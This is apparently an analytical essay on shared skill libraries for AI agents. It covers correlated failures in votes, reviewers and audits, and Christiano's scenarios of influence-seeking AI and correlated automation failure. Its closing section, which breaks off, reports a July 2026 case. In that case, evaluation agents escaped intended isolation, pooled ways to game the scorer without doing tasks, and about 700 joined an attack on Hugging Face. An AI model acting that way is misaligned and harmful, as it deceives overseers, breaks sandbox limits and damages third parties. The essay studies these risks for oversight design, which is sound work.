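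They reply that using several tests does not remove the temptation, because an applicant can choose one firm and learn to beat its test. They suggest averaging the test scores, so that a trick that works on only one test has little effect on the result.

In a shared skill library, the skills are like job applicants and the library's validation step is like the hiring test. A skill that games validation may reach every agent that uses the library, whereas an applicant who games a hiring test gets only one job. With several separate libraries, such a skill would be more likely to pass validation somewhere, but each success would affect fewer agents. Averaging several tests would help only if the tests had different weaknesses. For example, the shortcut of always answering N/A would do well on all of them if each accepted an empty reply.

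### Pooling knowledge and trying alternatives

Kleinberg and Raghavan's result depends on independent rankings bringing in more information than one shared ranking does. Hedden and Raghavan agree, but they argue that a shared system could use all of that information too. They simulated firms choosing among 1,000 candidates. The firms either shared a single noisy estimate of each candidate's quality, used their own separate estimates, or shared the average of those separate estimates. The shared average produced the best hires, the separate estimates came close behind, and the single estimate did worst.

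A skill library can pool information in a similar way, as SkillClaw and FedSkillGit do with the experience of many users. Procedures are harder to combine than estimates, however. A system can average two scores for a candidate, but if one instruction is to write 3 and another is to write 0.03, someone has to decide which is right. Pooling also doesn't correct a mistake that all the contributors make, which may happen when the agents share a base model.

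Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge that such pooling may be impractical, because somebody still has to produce the separate estimates. A successful library could make this problem worse. Once all agents load the shared skill, their sessions show how well it works but reveal little about other methods.

The objection Hedden and Raghavan find most convincing is that monoculture discourages people from trying alternatives. Suppose skill X works 80% of the time and skill Y 70% of the time. A library records one trial of each, and by bad luck X fails while Y succeeds, which has a 14% chance of happening. Agents always load the skill with the better record. Y's recorded success rate may fall to 70%, but it can never fall to zero. X's stays at zero because no agent tries it again, so all 1,000 agents will use the worse skill indefinitely.

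The agents in an information cascade made a similar mistake because they could see only one another's choices, but the agents here get stuck even though they can see every result. If five companies kept separate libraries and ran their own first trials, all five would get stuck this way only about once in 19,000 times.

Hedden and Raghavan prove a more general version, in which groups start with the same few results but keep separate records afterward. Given enough time, someone who could read all the records would be more likely to identify the better option than if everyone had shared one record from the start. The proof does not require any group to experiment on purpose.

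But separate records help only if someone compares them. Each company in the example still has a 14% chance of getting stuck this way. Another company's records would probably show that X is better, so the stuck company could recover if it saw them.

In hiring, firms that can't get their first choice must take someone else, which forces some experimentation. Every agent can load the same skill, so this objection is more serious for skill libraries than for employers. But Hedden and Raghavan note that a little randomness, or a few users with different tastes, can provide enough experimentation for everyone. If agents picked an alternative skill for even 1% of jobs, a fleet of 1,000 agents doing one job a day each would run about ten such trials daily, and X would soon recover from its bad start.

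### When many automated systems fail together

The safety version of the monoculture argument is about failures too widespread for society to recover from. *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) describes how this might happen. Training could produce AI systems that seek influence, because performing well in training is a way to gain it. Such systems would remain useful as long as that helped them gain influence, and people would come to depend on them.

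Eventually, society could no longer recover from what Christiano calls a "correlated automation failure". The influence-seeking systems would then have less reason to cooperate, since they could expect to keep whatever they gained in the collapse. Christiano expects the trigger to be a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. A few systems would fail, and the disruption would put others in situations unlike those in their training, causing them to fail too.

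In the discussion under the post, one reader objected that the most influential systems would have the most to lose from a collapse and so would try to prevent one. The reader compared such a collapse to every world leader launching a coup on the same day, which would be disastrous but is unlikely unless the leaders can coordinate. Another reader replied that tight coordination may be unnecessary, since many Chinese military commanders became warlords in the same period without tightly coordinating.

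A shared library matters to this disagreement because it allows agents to act alike without communicating or wanting influence. Suppose 1,000 purchasing agents load a skill with instructions to switch to a particular backup supplier when the main supplier's website goes down. The advice is sensible for any one agent. But if the backup can serve only 50 extra customers, it will fail when all 1,000 agents order within the same few minutes, and its regular customers' agents will then need another supplier too.

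The library could spread a harmful strategy from the one agent that discovered it to many that would never have found it on their own. The existence of the library is not evidence for the argument's other main premise, that training produces systems that seek influence.

A library can also make recovery easier, because an administrator can withdraw a skill much faster than a developer can retrain a model. This is less reassuring if the company has relied on the skill for years and no longer knows another way to do the work. Fixing a problem for everybody with one edit could also hide the risk of larger failures. Christiano worries that if people are good at stopping small failures, they may never see a medium-sized one that would warn them of a larger one.

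In a later talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano describes how large numbers of fast, expert AI systems could make the world hard for people to understand. A shared library may be safer in this respect than a thousand private ones, because people can carefully read and test one set of skills but are unlikely to do so for a thousand.

Whether that benefit outweighs the danger depends partly on whether the agents that monitor the work use the same library. Dung and Mai (2025) point out that the success of layered safeguards depends on how correlated the layers' failures are, so a faulty skill is more dangerous if the monitoring agents load it too.

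### Crop disease and bad seed

The word "monoculture" comes from farming, and both sides of the debate begin with that analogy. Kleinberg and Raghavan mention that a single pathogen can attack a whole crop. Hedden and Raghavan agree that planting several crops reduces the risk of losing everything, but warn against judging algorithms by a quick comparison with agriculture.

The comparison with crops is partly sound. A field of identical plants can do well for years simply because no disease that would kill them has arrived, just as a skill that mishandles leap years can work until February 29. In both cases, past success is weak evidence of safety. Each farmer also has a good reason to plant the variety with the highest yield, even if the region would be safer with several varieties.

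A faulty skill spreads differently from a crop disease. The disease passes from plant to plant, so farmers may have time to notice it and protect the next field. The skill passes from the library to the agents, and in a system like SkillClaw it reaches all of them by the next morning, as if a supplier had sold the same bad seed to every farm. Keeping the agents apart would not help, because they get the fault from the library.

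Error reproduction is closer to a disease, since a wrong lesson can multiply and return after an administrator deletes the original. Unlike an ordinary mistake in a skill, an attacker can also adapt to a popular skill, much as a pathogen can adapt to a common crop.

Agents also have defenses that plants lack. Some notice that a skill's instructions are not working and find another way, as DeepSeek-V4-Flash often did. An administrator can also replace a bad skill the day they discover it, whereas a farmer who discovers bad seed in June has usually lost the year's harvest. Finding and correcting the work that agents have already done with the bad skill may take much longer than replacing it.

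## The arithmetic of correlated failure

A company worried about bad work from its agents will usually add more checks, but even a modest amount of shared error can remove most of the benefit of adding them.

### Three reviewers

Suppose three reviewers check every piece of work, and each misses 10% of flaws. If their misses are independent, all three will miss the same flaw 0.1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001).

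Suppose 30% of each reviewer's misses have a common cause, such as a line in a shared skill that leads all three to overlook the same kind of flaw. This cause makes all three miss the same 3% of flaws. Each reviewer misses another 7% for separate reasons, but these misses coincide for only about 0.03% of flaws. In total, all three miss about 3% of flaws, which is 30 times the rate if their misses were independent.

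Engineers call this a common-cause failure, meaning several failures produced by one shared cause. The calculation is a version of the beta-factor model, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975 and which Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, describe as perhaps the most widely used. Beta (β) is the fraction of a component's failures that have a common cause. For n reviewers who each miss a fraction p of flaws:

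P(all miss) ≈ βp + [(1 − β)p]ⁿ

Adding reviewers shrinks only the second term. About 3.5% of flaws get past two reviewers, 3.03% get past three, and 3% still get past ten. With three reviewers, halving the misses they make for separate reasons would barely change the result, while halving the misses from the common cause would cut it to about 1.5%.

A β of 30% is high for machinery. One checklist for safety equipment gives this value only to systems rated worst on every factor, and another, in the IEC 61508 standard, gives sensors 1% to 10%. Nobody has a comparable checklist for agents that share skills. The model also assumes that a common cause disables every component, which is too pessimistic for agents that can work around a faulty skill.

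Rausand and Lundteigen divide a common cause into a root cause and a coupling factor, which is whatever exposes several components to the root cause. Their list of coupling factors includes "same procedures". When a skill library contains a wrong instruction, the instruction is the root cause and the library is the coupling factor, so a company can either correct the instruction or reduce the number of agents that depend on it.

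### When failure varies by task

Agents can fail together even if they never communicate and each makes its own random mistakes. In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (1985), Eckhardt and Lee proved this for computer programs. They were studying a method for critical systems such as flight control, in which separate teams write versions of the same program and the system uses the output that the majority of versions produce.

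Let θ be the fraction of all possible versions that would fail on a given task. Two versions picked at random both fail on that task with probability θ × θ. Averaging over all tasks gives:

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = p² + Var(θ)

E is the average over tasks, p is the average of θ, and Var(θ) is the variance of θ. If the versions failed independently, the probability would be p². A variance can't be negative, so the actual probability is at least p², and it equals p² only if θ is the same on practically every task.

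Suppose the failure probability θ is 0.01 on 90% of tasks and 0.91 on the other 10%. The average failure rate is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.91 = 10%. Two versions fail together with probability 0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.91², which is about 8.3%. Squaring the average, as if the failures were independent, would give only 1%.

A faulty skill can create this kind of variation. Suppose agents normally fail 1% of the time on every task, so two fail together once in 10,000 tasks. They then load the percentage skill that leaves out the multiplication by 100. A tenth of their tasks involve percentages, and on those tasks 91% of the agents follow the skill and fail, while the other tasks are unaffected. The average failure rate rises tenfold, while the rate of joint failure rises more than 800-fold.

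If a random half of the agents load the skill, θ on percentage tasks falls to 0.46 and the joint failure rate falls to about 2.1%. Halving the skill's use cuts joint failures by roughly three quarters because the skill makes a pair fail together only when both agents have it.

Making the agents more reliable does not necessarily make them less likely to fail together. If better testing removed all the failures on the unaffected tasks, the average failure rate would fall from 10% to 9.1%, but the joint rate would stay at 8.3%. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines a similar trade-off, in which testing makes each version more reliable but may make the versions less diverse. A library's validation step could have this effect, since it removes the same errors for every agent and leaves them all with the errors its tests miss.

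As in the Hanabi test, some of the variance may come from tasks that are hard for any agent.

### The effective number of agents

Correlation also reduces how much people can learn from consulting many agents. Let ρ be the correlation between two agents' failures, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always fail on the same tasks. If n agents have the same failure rate p and every pair has the same correlation, the variance of the fraction that fail is:

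p(1 − p)/n × [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

With independent agents, the factor in square brackets would be 1. The correlated agents therefore give an average as variable as that of a smaller independent group, whose size is:

n_eff = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

This formula comes from survey statistics, where people in the same cluster tend to give similar answers, so 100 people from one cluster provide less information than 100 unrelated people. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) applies it to teams of agents.

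If ρ is 0.3, 10 agents are equivalent to 2.7 independent ones, 100 are equivalent to about 3.3, and no number of agents is equivalent to more than 1/ρ, or 3.33. In the percentage example, ρ is Var(θ)/[p(1 − p)] = 0.81, and 100 agents are equivalent to only 1.2 independent ones.

The effective number concerns the variance of an average. It does not give the probability that every agent fails or that a majority is wrong, which also depends on how the failures are distributed over tasks. Two fleets of 100 agents illustrate the difference:

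| | Fleet A | Fleet B |
|---|---|---|
| How agents fail | On 30% of tasks, all have the same result, which is wrong a tenth of the time. On the rest, each fails independently 10% of the time. | On 27% of tasks, each fails independently 37% of the time. On the rest, none fails. |
| Average failure rate | 10% | 10% |
| Correlation (ρ) | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Effective number | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| Majority is wrong | 3% | Less than 0.1% |
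| All 100 fail | 3% | Practically never |

Fleet A follows the model in *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy*, where all agents share a single outcome with probability ρ and otherwise act independently. A majority vote is much more reliable in fleet B than in fleet A, even though both fleets have the same effective number.

### Four kinds of check

The next table applies four common checks to the percentage example. In the middle column, agents fail independently on 10% of each kind of task. In the right column, they also fail on 10% of tasks on average, but mostly on percentage tasks, because of the faulty skill.

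| Check | Independent failures | Shared faulty skill |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of three agents | Wrong on 2.8% of tasks | Wrong on 9.8% of tasks |
| Second reviewer who misses 10% of flaws on average | 1% of tasks have a flaw that gets through | 8.3% of tasks have a flaw that gets through |
| Comparison of 100 agents on a percentage task | About 10 stand out, and they are wrong | About 9 stand out, and they are right |
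| Audit of 30 random runs | 96% chance of finding a failure | 96% chance of finding a failure |

The reviewer in the right-hand column has loaded the same faulty skill, so it misses 91% of flaws on percentage tasks. The auditor does not use the skill and can tell whether a result is right.

### Majority vote

A vote corrects mistakes that only a minority of agents make. Eckhardt and Lee show that as the number of voters grows, the vote's error rate approaches the fraction of tasks on which θ is above one half (plus half of any tasks on which it is exactly one half). In the percentage example that fraction is 10%, so a vote among very many agents is no better than a single agent. Five voters, with an error rate of 9.9%, do slightly worse than three because a larger group is more likely to have a majority that followed the skill.

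Voting still helps when θ stays below one half, though often less than people expect. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's illustrations, the average version fails on 2 tasks in 10,000 and no task defeats more than 10% of versions. Five versions would bring the majority's failure rate below one in a billion if they failed independently, but with this variation between tasks it takes 17. Eckhardt and Lee made up these figures because they had no data on real programs. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus found in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) that voting greatly reduced failures even though the agents' programs often failed together.

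*State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (Li and Hai, 2026) calculates the limit under a different model. Each agent's decision depends on a hidden score that is partly shared by all the agents, and ρ is the correlation between these scores rather than between failures. If each agent is right with probability a, the error rate of a majority vote approaches Φ(−Φ⁻¹(a)/√ρ) as the number of agents grows, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For agents that are right 90% of the time, this limit is about 1% when ρ is 0.3 and about 5% when ρ is 0.6.

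*Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) points out that the right answer to an open-ended question can win with less than half of the votes if the wrong answers differ. If 40 of 100 agents calculate a figure correctly and the other 60 each make a different mistake, the right figure is still the most common. But a faulty skill tends to produce the same wrong answer every time. If the 60 agents had all left out the multiplication by 100, their shared wrong figure would win.

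### Second reviewer

Adding a reviewer works differently from voting, because a flaw gets through only if the agent makes it and the reviewer misses it. For each task, let b be the probability that the agent makes a flaw and t the probability that the reviewer misses it. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* gives the probability that a flaw gets through as:

P(flaw gets through) = E[b] × E[t] + Cov(b, t)

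The covariance, Cov(b, t), is positive when the reviewer tends to miss flaws on the same tasks where the agent tends to make them. It can also be negative. Suppose the agent fails as in the percentage example, and the reviewer misses only 1% of flaws in tasks involving percentages and 11% elsewhere. The reviewer's miss rate still averages 10% across tasks, but only 0.2% of tasks have an undetected flaw, compared with 8.3% for the reviewer with the faulty skill.

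A reviewer's average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to its usefulness. Even a reviewer that misses 30% of flaws on every kind of task would let through only 3% in this example. A company that picks the most accurate reviewing agent on a general test could get less protection than it would from a weaker agent that does not use the skill.

To detect the problem, the company can divide the rate at which the reviewer misses the agent's own flaws by the rate at which it misses flaws planted by someone else. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* calls this the coincident-failure ratio. It is 1 if the agent and reviewer fail independently. In the percentage example, the reviewer misses 83% of the agent's own flaws but only 10% of flaws planted evenly across tasks, so the ratio is 8.3. The source of the planted flaws must not use the skill, or it will share the skill's blind spots.

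### Comparison with peers

When nobody knows the right answer, unusual behavior can point to an error. *Bugs as Deviant Behavior* (Engler, Chen and colleagues) used this idea to find hundreds of errors in the Linux and OpenBSD operating systems. If programmers follow one operation with another in 999 cases out of 1,000, the remaining case is probably a mistake. *SCOUT* (Wang, 2026) similarly finds faulty processors during language model training by comparing processors that should be doing identical work.

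Wang lists three conditions for this comparison to work: the fault must change something observable, there must be peers doing equivalent work, and the faulty agents must be a minority. A single update to a shared library can make them a majority. On a percentage task, about 91 of 100 agents use the faulty method, and the comparison flags the nine that correctly multiplied by 100. An administrator who trusted it might switch those nine to the faulty method, or a system that learns from unusual runs might record the correct method as an error.

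If the library first released the skill to five agents, their results would stand out from the other 95 and someone could investigate. SkillClaw's overnight updates leave no period when only some agents have the new skill. Comparing agents with their own past behavior would still reveal a change, but a correct new skill would also change their behavior.

Disagreement among agents can be useful even when most of them are wrong. Engler and colleagues note that if two beliefs contradict each other, at least one is wrong, even if nobody knows which. The nine agents give the administrator a reason to work out the percentage by hand, unless the administrator assumes the majority is right.

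### Random audit

An audit can avoid these problems by checking randomly chosen runs against the facts instead of against other agents. If 1% of runs contain a flaw that the auditor would recognize, the chance that 300 random runs include at least one is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. Similar arithmetic limits how common a flaw could be if the audit finds none. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) explain in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* that if a complication has not occurred in n operations, the 95% upper limit on its true rate is about 3/n. For 300 clean runs, that limit is about 1%.

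This works even if the agents' failures are correlated, because the auditor chooses the runs at random. However, the sample should cover many days. If a shared flaw makes every agent fail on one day in a hundred, 300 audits on a single day have a 1% chance of finding it, while one audit a day for 300 days has a 95% chance.

The auditor must also be able to recognize the flaw. An auditing agent that loaded the faulty skill and overlooked 91% of the bad runs would have only a 24% chance of finding at least one in the sample of 300. If it overlooked all of them, a larger sample would not help. Even a perfect auditor needs about 30,000 audits to find a flaw that affects 1 run in 10,000.

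When agents share a skill, finding a flaw in it is more valuable. Suppose 1,000 agents each have a private skill with a different flaw that affects 1% of runs. An audit of 300 runs would find about three of the flaws, and each repair would help one agent. If all the agents share one skill with one such flaw, the audit would still find about three bad runs, but one repair would help all 1,000 agents.

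Locasto, Sidiroglou and Keromytis (2005), in *Application Communities*, proposed that identical copies of a program divide the work of monitoring for faults, with each copy warning the others when it detects one. They estimated that 15,000 copies of the Apache web server could watch for new faults together, with each one running 6% slower.

The US Air Force faced a similar choice when it planned to run nearly identical software on all its desktop computers. *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software* (Schneider, 2008) reports what a workshop concluded about the plan. Experts could set up one standard configuration carefully, whereas thousands of different ones would almost certainly include some with mistakes. But a programming flaw in the standard software would expose every computer to the same attack. The workshop recommended keeping the plan but automatically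 varying how programs arrange their data in memory, so that an attack that worked on one computer would often fail on another.

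## Evidence that redundant checks fail together

Formulas show how much protection a company could lose when its checks share errors, but the actual loss has to be measured. The oldest well-known measurement is of human programmers.

### Twenty-seven programmers

In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the idea behind N-version programming, the majority-vote method that Eckhardt and Lee had analyzed. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program from the same specification, without communicating. Each program had to decide whether to launch a missile interceptor, given a set of radar points and 15 conditions, most of them geometric. Each first had to pass 200 random tests, and the researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million more.

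The students' programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Ron and colleagues report that the experimenters later traced most of the joint failures to a few kinds of mistake, mainly in the geometry. The students had not copied from each other, so they had probably found the same parts of the problem hard.

### The same task for coding agents

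Ron and colleagues repeated the experiment in June 2026 with AI coding agents. They gave the original specification to five agent systems, which ran 23 models between them, and asked each combination of system and model for a separate version in each of Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 acceptance tests.

On the million random inputs, 27 of the 48 programs never failed. Two or more of the others failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently. Using different programming languages didn't prevent shared failures. Both programs failed at least once in 146 of the pairs written in different languages, and in 81 of those pairs they failed on exactly the same inputs.

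Most of the overlap came from one mistake. Two of the conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius, so the program has to find the smallest circle that contains them. Many programs instead calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much too big if the points form a long, flat triangle. Two other conditions were ambiguous about how to measure an angle, and two methods that are equivalent in exact arithmetic gave different answers because the specification required comparing numbers with a tolerance. The faults were therefore concentrated in hard or ambiguous parts of the specification, though the circle conditions seem to have been hard rather than ambiguous.

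The researchers then formed every possible group of three programs, 17,296 in all, and took a majority vote in each. Single programs failed 387 times on average, and groups failed 131 times. Of the groups, 11,844 (68%) never failed, compared with 56% of single programs. The worst program failed 10,469 times and the worst group 419 times.

The reported counts imply that 18 of the 48 programs failed on the same 419 inputs. Any group of three containing at least two of those programs therefore failed on all 419. These 5,406 groups account for nearly all the failures that remained after voting.

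If failures had been independent, the average group would have failed on about 0.3 inputs instead of 131, so correlation made voting far less effective. Voting still removed two-thirds of the failures, which is worthwhile if extra versions take little work to produce.

### A specification and a skill

Every agent in this experiment read the same specification, much as agents with a shared library read the same skill. This is only an analogy, because the experiment had no skill library. It also had no group of agents working from differently worded specifications, so it can't show how many joint failures came from the shared text and how many from the difficulty of the task.

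A specification also differs from a skill because it defines the right answer, while a skill explains how to get there and may be wrong. A skill with the correct method for finding the smallest circle could have repaired most of the 18 faulty programs, but one with the wrong method could have spread the mistake to the other 30.

A vote among all 48 programs would have been right on the 419 inputs, because 30 programs did not share the fault. If seven of those 30 had picked up the wrong method from a skill, the faulty programs would have outvoted the correct ones 25 to 23.

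### More problems and more models

A single specification is a narrow test, and a fault in two of its conditions dominated the results. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) used 224 programming-contest problems, twelve models and five languages. It excluded problems that nearly every program solved or nearly every program failed, since those reveal little about differences between programs.

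The researchers measured the share of the possible gain that voting delivered. Suppose single programs are fully correct 88% of the time, a vote among independent programs would be correct 96% of the time, and the actual vote is correct 92% of the time. The vote has delivered half of the possible gain. In the study, groups of three delivered 43% of it and groups of five 44%. When all the programs in a group came from the same model, these figures fell to 27% and 24%.

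Mixing models therefore helped, but it achieved less than half of the possible gain. Some of the shortfall probably reflects differences in test difficulty, because the calculation treats all tests of a program as equally hard. Programs failed together even more on unusual inputs, such as the largest allowed values. The researchers also read the code and found that programs that failed different tests often contained the same fault, so counting shared test failures can miss some of the similarity.

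### How alike are models' mistakes?

Two studies from 2025 compared models' mistakes on multiple-choice questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On one leaderboard with 71 models, this rate averaged 60%, compared with 33% if the models had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. On another with 349 models and more answer options, it averaged 42%, compared with 13% for random choices. The comparison with random choices somewhat exaggerates the similarity, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others.

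The same study simulated a job market in which 20 employers each used a randomly chosen model to pick the top quarter of applicants for interview. About 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the rankings had been random and unrelated, about 0.3% would have got none. Some of those rejected everywhere may have been unsuitable, but for many of the others, applying to more employers helped much less than it seemed to.

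Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure called CAPA, for chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Here c_obs is the probability that two models give the same answer, averaged over the questions. The researchers calculate it from the probability each model assigns to each option. The term c_exp is how often two independent models with the same accuracy would agree if their mistakes were spread evenly over the wrong options.

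For example, suppose two models are each right on 80% of four-option questions. If they were independent, they would agree about 65% of the time, mostly because both were right. If they instead agree 85% of the time, κ is (0.85 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or about 0.57. κ is 0 for independent models and 1 for models that always give the same answers with certainty. Adjusting for accuracy matters because two accurate models agree often even if their mistakes are unrelated.

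### Judges that favor similar models

Goel and colleagues used the measure to test models as judges. Nine models marked other models' written answers as right or wrong, without an answer key. All nine gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct, compared with 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's. But on the multiple-choice version of the questions, the Llama model scored 51% and the smaller Qwen model 41%.

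A judge can favor similar models without preferring their style. If the judge believes a wrong answer, it will mark that answer as correct. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* used one model's answers as the key for grading others. The grades were too high for models weaker than the judge and too low for stronger ones, which lost marks for correct answers to questions the judge had gotten wrong. A validation step that relies on a model's judgment, like SkillClaw's, could therefore accept a mistake that the judge shares and reject a correction that the judge doesn't understand.

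Goel and colleagues also grouped 130 models by accuracy and compared only models from different developers within each group. As in the other study, similarity rose with accuracy. If this trend continued, AI reviewers would become less independent as models improved and people relied on them more. But the models in both studies are now old.

### Newer models

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested more recent models as judges that had to pick the better of two answers. The table shows the results on 400 pairs, with the effective number calculated by the formula from survey statistics given earlier.

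| Panel of judges | Average accuracy | Correlation of errors | Effective number | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open-weight models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 1.6 | 88.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Six leading models and the five small ones | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from three different companies, yet they made errors together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Three independent judges with 92% accuracy would reach about 98% by majority vote. These three reached 93.3%, so voting added about one percentage point instead of six. Some of their joint errors may come from incorrect benchmark labels, because judges who answered those items correctly would all be marked wrong.

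Adding the small models made the panel much more independent but slightly less accurate than the three best judges. Choosing judges only by how little their errors overlapped would have produced the less accurate panel.

On generated code, by contrast, Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models had more distinctive failures than weaker ones. Part of this difference may come from how they measured similarity. On ten tests, two programs that each fail one test can have a similarity score as high as 3. If one program fails one test and the other fails five, the score can't exceed 1, even if the weaker program also fails the test that the stronger one failed. It is therefore unclear whether models' mistakes become more alike on every kind of task as the models improve.

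Correlations between pairs of models can also understate how often a whole group fails together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 67 models the same 330 mathematics questions, and all 67 were wrong on 17 of them (5.2%). A statistical model based on the correlation between each pair predicted that this would happen on about 2.3% of questions. Voting cannot help on those 17 questions, since none of the models has the right answer. Because there are only 17, a few errors in the answer key would change the result considerably.

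### Reviewers and testers

Companies are more likely to ask a second model to review work than to ask 67 models to vote. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 samples of one model's work, which included code, tutorials and presentation scripts. Two reviews by that model, each in a fresh session, found 42.7% of the errors. Replacing one of those reviews with one by GPT-5.4 raised this to 56.7%. But this was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the improvement may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a more independent one.

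Review by a different model can even make the work worse. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026), GPT-5.5 reviewed programs written by Claude Opus 4.7, and the reviewed programs passed significantly fewer tests than the original drafts. GPT-5.5 did improve its own drafts when it reviewed them, fixing 21 programs and breaking 6. Claude Opus 4.7 fixed 3 of its own and broke 3.

Several reviewers can also miss the same flaws. *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026) reports a test of five models on 150 code samples. All five found something in 55 samples, and none found anything in 19. Combining the findings of two models added false alarms but few real bugs.

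What a tester has read may matter more than which model it runs on. If an agent misunderstands a specification and then writes both the code and the tests, the code will pass. Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, compared an agent's own tests with tests written by a model in a fresh session, which had not seen the agent's conversation or reasoning. The fresh session's tests caught more of the 46 faults the researchers had planted in three small services. Running the fresh session on another company's model did not increase the number caught.

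The agent in this study had understood the specification correctly, but its tests were incomplete. The experiment therefore supports using a separate tester, but it doesn't show how often a writer and tester share a misunderstanding. A fresh session also offers less separation if it loads the same skills as the writer, because it still has the instructions that may have misled the writer.

### One library for the writer, reviewer and tester

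Companies use models to write software, to review and protect it, and to look for weaknesses in it, and *Builder, Defender, Breaker* extends the argument to all three roles. If the same model fills all three, it may tend to write the same flaws that it tends to miss in review and testing. The paper lists other things the roles can share, including training data, instructions and retrieval sources. A skill library supplies both instructions and retrieved information.

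The faulty percentage skill shows how this could happen. The writer follows the skill and enters 0.03 where the correct figure is 3. The reviewer loads the skill, sees that the calculation matches it, and approves the spreadsheet. The tester calculates the expected result with the same skill and also gets 0.03. The spreadsheet passes both checks because the reviewer and the tester relied on the same wrong instruction as the writer.

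Suppose all three roles fail at the rates in the earlier percentage example, which average 10% but reach 91% on percentage tasks. A flaw then gets past everyone on about 7.5% of tasks, compared with 0.1% if the failures were independent. If only the tester stops using the skill and misses 10% of flaws on every kind of task, the figure falls to about 0.8%.

These rates are invented, and the paper reports no experiment on the three roles. It treats the claim that the roles fail together as a hypothesis, supported by studies of pairs of programs and of models that judge other models. Real reviewers may do better than those in the example, because one that looks at the original trade data might notice that 0.03% is implausibly small. A reviewer told only to check that the writer followed the skill probably won't notice this.

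### From shared models to shared instructions

Most of the evidence on joint failures comes from comparing different models. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, argue that researchers should compare agents' complete configurations, including their instructions, memory and tools, but their experiment compared 38 models without any of these. Pairs of models whose writing differed more in structure tended to share fewer mistakes on other tasks, though the relationship was fairly weak. It is still unknown whether agents with different skills would show a similar pattern.

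The few results on shared instructions are mixed. Nogueira and colleagues compared three kinds of request for code: a plain one, one that asked for step-by-step reasoning, and one that asked for an unconventional solution. Programs written from the same kind of request were hardly more likely to fail together than programs written from different kinds. On their main benchmark, Hossain and colleagues similarly found that judges with the same prompt format did not have more strongly correlated errors.

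*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested small models on estimating quantities, and different runs of a model sometimes used different versions of the prompt. After the researchers subtracted each question's average error, the remaining errors of copies in the same run had a correlation of up to 0.65. When they also subtracted the run's own average for the question, the correlation almost disappeared. The copies' errors had apparently shifted in the same direction because they shared a prompt. But this shared shift accounted for at most 11% of the variation in errors in the six models affected, and the difficulty of particular questions mattered much more.

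The results may be mixed because some prompts influence the answer more than others. A skill often contains facts or formulas that could be wrong, while a request to reason step by step contains none. Ali's models copied answer letters from shared examples, and Dong and colleagues' agents failed with one skill on tasks they passed with another. A faulty skill would therefore probably cause more joint failures than a shared style of prompt.

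It is less certain that oversight would fail as a result, because none of these experiments gave a writer and its reviewer the same faulty skill. Researchers could test this with little effort by collecting work that contains an error from a known faulty skill and having one model review every piece twice, once with the skill loaded and once without. Any increase in missed errors would come from the skill, because the model and the work would be the same both times.

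## The July 2026 case of agents pooling strategies

In the experiments described so far, researchers decided what the agents would share. In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI security evaluation set up a shared store themselves, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another. They used it to pool ways of satisfying the evaluation's scorer without doing the tasks. About 700 of them also joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The most detailed account of their behavior is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a joint report by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organization.

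### From one request to 700 agents

The evaluation used the benchmark introduced in *ExploitGym* (2026). Each task gives an agent a program with a known security flaw, and the agent must use that flaw to retrieve hidden data, which serves as the answer. Some tasks are impossible to solve this way because the flaw does not lead to the data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models. Of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board, 93% were among those 198.

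The agents ran separately but got software from the same internal service, and they discovered that they could leave messages for each other there.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| July 8, evening | An agent that had judged its task impossible posted a request for help. |
| Three hours later | 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. |
| July 9 | Another agent with the same task and a larger budget began to hand out work. |
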